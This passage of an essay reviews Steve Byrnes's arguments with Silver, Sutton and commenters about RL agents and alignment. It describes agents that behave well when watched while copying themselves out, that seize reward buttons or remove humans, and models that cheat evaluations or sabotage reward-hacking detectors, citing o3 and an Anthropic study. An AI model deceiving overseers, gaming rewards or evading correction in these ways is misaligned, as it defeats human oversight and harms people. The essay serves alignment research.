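A different commenter thought developers could get the same result without copying the brain. The commenter argued that evolution favoured people who seemed like good allies, and that this produced people who really care about their friends. Developers could select for trustworthy AIs in a similar way, and could watch everything those AIs do. Byrnes answered that evolution was selecting the reward function, whereas RL programmers normally write one and train an agent on it. A scheming AI could also copy any honest behaviour that earned more reward. Developers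 could instead search over reward functions, but his "snake pit" objection applies unless the functions they search include a good one.

### Can caring come from the agent's own learning?

The commenter cousin_it pointed out that many mathematicians would refuse a drug that made them feel they had solved a famous problem, because they want to have actually solved it. Cousin_it argued that an agent's own RL can't produce this attachment to reality, and that the agent has to inherit it from some outside process, as people inherit it from evolution and culture.

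He applied this to Byrnes's agent that gets reward when someone presses a button. A very simple agent would be satisfied with a video of the button being pressed, and a smarter one would want the real press. An agent slightly smarter than that would notice the wire behind the button and go straight for the reward signal. He thought it would be very hard to stop at the right point.

Byrnes replied that a video brings no reward, so a learning agent soon loses interest in it. The wire would bring reward, but an agent that values the button can refuse the wire, just as people can refuse cocaine. Greater intelligence doesn't change this, because understanding how a drug works doesn't make a person addicted to it.

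This answers the claim that a smarter agent must eventually go for the wire, although Byrnes agrees that an agent that tried it once would want to do it again. It doesn't explain how to make an agent value people rather than buttons. On that question, Byrnes and cousin_it are closer than they seem. Byrnes thinks evolution works partly by setting the reward function, as when it gave people a fear of heights. An agent inherits an inborn reward function too, so cousin_it's conclusion is compatible with Byrnes's programme, as long as someone can write the right reward function.

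### Wei Dai's doubts about handing over the future

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital currency, asked what would happen if an AI's circumstances changed faster than people could correct its reward function. Byrnes suggested that people could give AIs social and moral drives they approve of, then accept whatever those AIs come to want after they learn and reflect. Each generation does something similar when it leaves the world to the next.

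Wei Dai said he is comfortable with that only when the next generation can't do anything irreversible. Until now, later generations could repair earlier mistakes, but advanced technology could let an AI lock in its values permanently. He also doubted that human-like drives would make an AI good at philosophy, because nobody understands what good philosophical reasoning is or how humans came to do it. If objective moral truths exist, an AI's ability to find and act on them may matter more than the instincts it starts with.

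Byrnes replied that human ethics comes from combining reasoning with social instincts, so if that process can have good results in people, it can also have them in an AI with both. Programmers might even improve on people by weakening the AI's desire for status. Wei Dai worries that the AI might lack some ingredient nobody has identified, and Byrnes's conditional argument doesn't rule that out.

Byrnes agreed that a single dominant AI would be an irreversible point of failure for the future. He expects one anyway, because he thinks powerful AI will need so little computing power that governments won't be able to stop it from spreading. He therefore suggests that human-like drives may be the "least bad option". Wei Dai's objections are more persuasive to anyone who thinks the world could still wait.

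## Can the problem wait until such agents exist?

RL researchers usually fix an agent's faults after seeing them, a process Byrnes calls the debugging loop. They train an agent and watch what it does. If they don't like the result, they switch it off, change the reward function or the training environment, and try again. To fix the Coast Runners boat that drove in circles, for example, they might reward it for passing waypoints along the course or remove the objects that earned it points.

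Byrnes thinks the loop explains how people like Silver and Sutton get impressive results from RL even though specification gaming and goal misgeneralization remain unsolved. He expects it to keep working for quite a while, with better demonstrations and growing profits, and then to fail irreversibly.

### Why the loop would stop working

The loop depends on people noticing a fault and being able to correct it. Byrnes argues that if an agent plans well enough, it will anticipate the correction and plan around it, just as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed brings a packed lunch. An agent that wants something its programmers don't want does better if they never find out. So it might behave well under observation while it gathers money and copies itself onto outside computers.

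Silver and Sutton hope that signs of human concern would change a bad reward function before it did much damage. That could work with an agent that causes concern while people can still switch it off, but the agent Byrnes describes avoids causing concern until they no longer can.

There may be a stage in between, when agents try to hide dangerous behaviour and fail. Byrnes accepts in a footnote that such warnings might come, but he expects developers to train away the visible behaviour, congratulate themselves and carry on. He points to the muted reactions when Microsoft's Bing chatbot made death threats and when OpenAI's o3 model deceived users. He is predicting how companies will behave, and he would be wrong if a company stopped work after an agent tried to escape and failed.

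He also warns against treating profit as a sign of safety. Slave owners made money for a long time from people who would have revolted if they could.

### Is alignment a normal engineering problem?

One commenter, without endorsing it, wrote the reply that a "smart Silver-sympathetic" reader might give. Such a reader would accept that alignment is a real problem and that Silver's sketch doesn't solve it, but would argue that researchers will be able to iterate before AIs can do anything that threatens humanity's existence. On this view, alignment is a "normal" problem and a small part of building beneficial AI, so Silver can reasonably spend most of his time on the rest. The commenter also noted the usual objection that feedback fails once agents take actions people can't evaluate.

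Byrnes answered that the reply also assumes a practical solution exists. Nobody will know whether one does until someone finds it, and he thinks nobody should pursue this kind of AI if there isn't one. That is a good reason to work on alignment early, but it doesn't show that iteration would fail. The case that iteration would fail rests on his claim about agents that foresee correction.

### Would gaming hold back capabilities first?

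In an exchange under *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a commenter suggested a more hopeful possibility, that companies may have to solve specification gaming before they can build extremely capable agents. The tools for controlling an agent's motives would then arrive along with the capabilities that make them necessary.

The commenter noted that AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, became superhuman in games that offered almost nothing to exploit. Most real work is easier to fake. The commenter imagined a million AI researchers trying to automate their own research, but producing wrong papers that looked good and code that earned reward but didn't work. Progress would stop until someone fixed the rewards.

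Byrnes replied that people can avoid this by waiting to see whether the work succeeds before they reward it. A person can tell that an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one. Waiting makes rewards rare, so the agent must be able to learn from rare rewards. Byrnes thinks any sufficiently powerful AI will have that ability.

The commenter objected that human grading would be slow and expensive, and would lose most of the value of automation. Byrnes answered with an example in which someone gives an agent a bank account containing $100,000 and promises to press a reward button if they can later withdraw $1 billion from it. After the withdrawal, they spend a year checking for law-breaking or other misconduct before pressing the button. The agent does all the work, and the person needs only competent lawyers and accountants.

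The commenter replied that an agent able to earn $1 billion could probably seize the button, and that if it went a year without doing so, there would be grounds for optimism. Byrnes agreed, provided the agent could have seized the button and chose not to. He had in mind an agent that wants the button but can't yet reach it, like an addict who obeys the only person who can make the drug.

Byrnes and the commenter also disagreed about whether the button could be used to get the agent to do alignment research. Byrnes thinks the agent would try to produce a convincing answer, whether or not it was correct. He takes it as proven that people can believe wrong arguments about alignment, because experts have argued about it for years. The commenter thinks that in many fields checking a solution is much easier than finding one, and called this their biggest disagreement.

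Another participant expected fixes for gaming to work in every case developers test and then fail in more extreme ones. The first commenter said the danger depends on when that happens. An early failure would force companies to invest in alignment, and a late one might leave time for AI to do the alignment research. The bad case is in between, when AI can automate AI research but not yet alignment research. The other participant doubted that companies would learn from an early failure, since in their experience companies keep releasing predictably unsafe systems.

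### How far a reward button could go

Byrnes developed the example in *Reward button alignment* (2025), where he calls the idea a terrible plan but expects people to try it. The programmers would first let the agent learn about the world, then turn off its other drives or make them much weaker than the reward from the button. They would show the agent the button on video, press it a few times, and build a record of keeping their promises.

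Byrnes thinks the agent would come to want the button pressed, because the press is an easily recognised event just before every reward. There is no such event from which an agent could learn to want to be helpful. This makes the button an unusually easy case of giving an agent a chosen goal, but wanting the button pressed is still dangerous.

A commenter doubted even the easy part, because people addicted to drugs often wish they didn't want them or look for better ones. Byrnes answered that people have many competing drives, which his set-up excludes from the start.

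The arrangement fails once the agent can manipulate people or take the button. Byrnes isn't sure what it would do then. It might force people to keep pressing the button, drug them so that they want to, or build a robot to press it. He thinks it would probably want to get rid of most or all humans, since they might interfere.

Developers could try to make the reward harder to steal. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Byrnes quotes, suggests rewarding an AI with secret number keys that its operators can destroy if it rebels. The first key gives the AI 99% of the maximum value it could get, the second gives 99% of what remains, and so on. Suppose the AI believes that cooperating carries less than a 1% risk of losing the next key, and that rebelling carries at least a 2% risk. The first key alone then makes cooperation worth more than 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 of the maximum. If a successful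 rebel gets everything and a failed one gets nothing, rebellion is worth at most 0.98.

The margin is tiny, and it disappears if the AI thinks it can rebel more safely or doesn't trust its operators to reward it. Byrnes adds that nobody can simply give such a scale of values to an agent that learns its goals. He considers the keys only slightly better than a button on a wall.

He also considers using the button to get a better alignment plan from the agent, with two copies of it debating whether a proposal would work. He finds the idea more interesting than he used to, but still expects it to fail. Both copies would gain from taking control of the buttons, so they would have a reason to work together against the people judging them.

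### Sutton's view of AI successors

Sutton questions whether people should be so afraid of AIs. In a talk that Byrnes quotes, Sutton said, "They don't even exist yet. And already we're worried." He asked whether the threat comes from the AIs themselves or from people's readiness to expect the worst of an unfamiliar "other".

Byrnes replied that Sutton, in his own essay, reasons about future AIs' algorithms to predict what they will be able to do, and that people can reason about the AIs' motives in the same way. He also argued that fear of outsiders is sometimes justified. Europeans in the Americas could have gained from peaceful trade, but they gained more by killing or enslaving people and taking their property. The comparison shows that opportunities for trade don't always protect the weaker side, but whether AIs would want to act as the Europeans did depends on the argument about rewards.

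Byrnes also complains that Sutton seems to see only two options: building superintelligence as fast as possible despite the risk of extinction, or banning it forever under a global dictatorship. Byrnes calls this an "outrageously false dichotomy", because people could also try to build a superintelligence that treats them well. He doesn't think Sutton wants humanity to die out, but suggests that Sutton may consider extinction a risk worth taking to avoid a permanent ban. Sutton replied on X, and Byrnes answered him there.

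In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that digital intelligences or augmented humans will inevitably succeed today's humans. His reasons were that no single authority speaks for humanity, that researchers will eventually understand intelligence and go beyond the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He said people can choose whether to see these successors as their offspring. Even if he is right, what the successors want still matters, and Byrnes is asking how to influence that.

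### Silver's new company

Byrnes credits Silver for supporting the statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. He also finds Silver more frustrating than Sutton, because Silver takes the problem seriously in public but, in Byrnes's view, hasn't given it the effort he gave AlphaGo. Byrnes suggests that if the danger doesn't motivate Silver, he could treat the missing reward function as a fascinating unsolved problem in RL.

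Silver has since committed himself further to RL. According to Fortune, Ineffable Intelligence was formed in November 2025 and made him a director on 16 January 2026. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that he thinks language models are fundamentally limited because they are built on human knowledge. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin announced their firm Sequoia's investment and described the planned system with the words "No pre-training. No imitation."

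This is close to the kind of agent Byrnes warns about. It would lack the imitation of people that he thinks keeps chatbots fairly decent. In *The Superlearner*, Index Ventures, another investor, quotes Silver saying the company should represent "the best of humanity, for humanity". That states a purpose, but Byrnes is asking for the reward function that would achieve it.

### Did developers fix the dishonesty?

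In April 2025, Byrnes made a prediction about language models that people can now check. The commenter who hoped gaming would hold back capabilities had cited lying and cheating by o3. Byrnes replied that if a model can learn that correct maths answers are good, it can learn in the same way that flagrant lying and cheating are bad. He expected the big AI companies to correct what he considered a minor fault in training "in the very near future without any new ideas", though he also asked whether he was missing something.

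In *Steve Byrnes's Shortform*, Byrnes also questioned whether o3's behaviour was reward hacking. The examples came from people using the finished model, which no longer receives reward. He said nobody knew whether the model had earned reward by cheating during training.

Later evidence suggests that he was too optimistic about how soon the problem would go away. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (August 2026) says that reward hacking has become substantially worse and more sophisticated as companies have scaled up RL. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* says that older systems usually found their tricks by accident, while recent language models often reason about how someone will evaluate them and then cheat on purpose, sometimes in several steps.

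Byrnes may still be right that the remedies are ordinary. *We need to RL less* argues that developers cause some of the cheating by training models on tasks too hard for them. It recommends tasks that a model passes in about four tries on average, along with closer monitoring, environments that are harder to exploit, and checks that an honest solution exists. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* also mostly blames poor incentives in RL. It describes models that try to look successful out of a jumble of habits and motives, without a coherent plan to do harm, but it warns that the problem would eventually be catastrophic if left unsolved.

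The same record counts against the hope that gaming would hold back capabilities. Language models became much more capable between April 2025 and August 2026 while continuing to cheat. Gaming might still become a barrier at higher levels of capability, but companies did not have to eliminate it to get this far.

### What language models can show about RL agents

Anthropic published a more direct experiment in November 2025, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. The researchers took a pretrained language model and taught it ways to cheat on programming tasks, through either extra training documents or its instructions. They then trained it by RL on programming environments that they knew were exploitable and that Anthropic had used for its own models.

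The model learned to cheat and began to misbehave in other ways the training had not rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of cases.

Standard safety training then made the model behave well in ordinary conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. This resembles what Byrnes fears from the debugging loop, in which developers correct the behaviour they can see and leave the rest. But the researchers found the remaining problem and remedies for it. One was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared.

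That remedy suggests the harm spread because the model had learned from human text that people who cheat are often untrustworthy in other ways, and that permission made the cheating less of a sign of untrustworthiness. An agent trained without human text would not have learned this association, so the harm might not spread in the same way and the remedy might not work. The experiment still supports the more general point that a flawed reward can affect behaviour far beyond the task it was meant for.

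Byrnes doesn't rely on today's chatbots as evidence for his forecast. In a Doom Debates interview, he discussed why a capable and friendly programming agent such as Claude Code hadn't reassured him. The programme's summary describes RL as a "thin layer" on top of such models. His *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) predicts that specification gaming will return as a serious problem in the next kind of AI, because programmers will write its reward functions in code rather than natural language. This makes his position consistent, but also hard to refute with evidence of good behaviour by language models.

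In December 2026, the strongest public AI systems are still language models, although they receive much more RL than in early 2025. Byrnes still excluded them from his warning in July, in *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI*. Language models have also solved open problems in mathematics, which weakens the argument that AI would have to move away from human data to make discoveries. Silver and Sutton can reply that training on checkable results contributed to that progress, as they predicted. Investors have funded Silver's company, which shows confidence in a larger shift but isn't evidence that the shift will work.

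If the shift does come, Byrnes isn't sure how long developers would have to iterate. His post predicts a long period of profit before the debugging loop fails. In the comments, he says there may be no such period, because once someone discovers how to build very powerful AI, a misaligned superintelligence could follow too quickly for anyone to profit from the stages in between. He calls this an unpopular opinion and doesn't defend it there.
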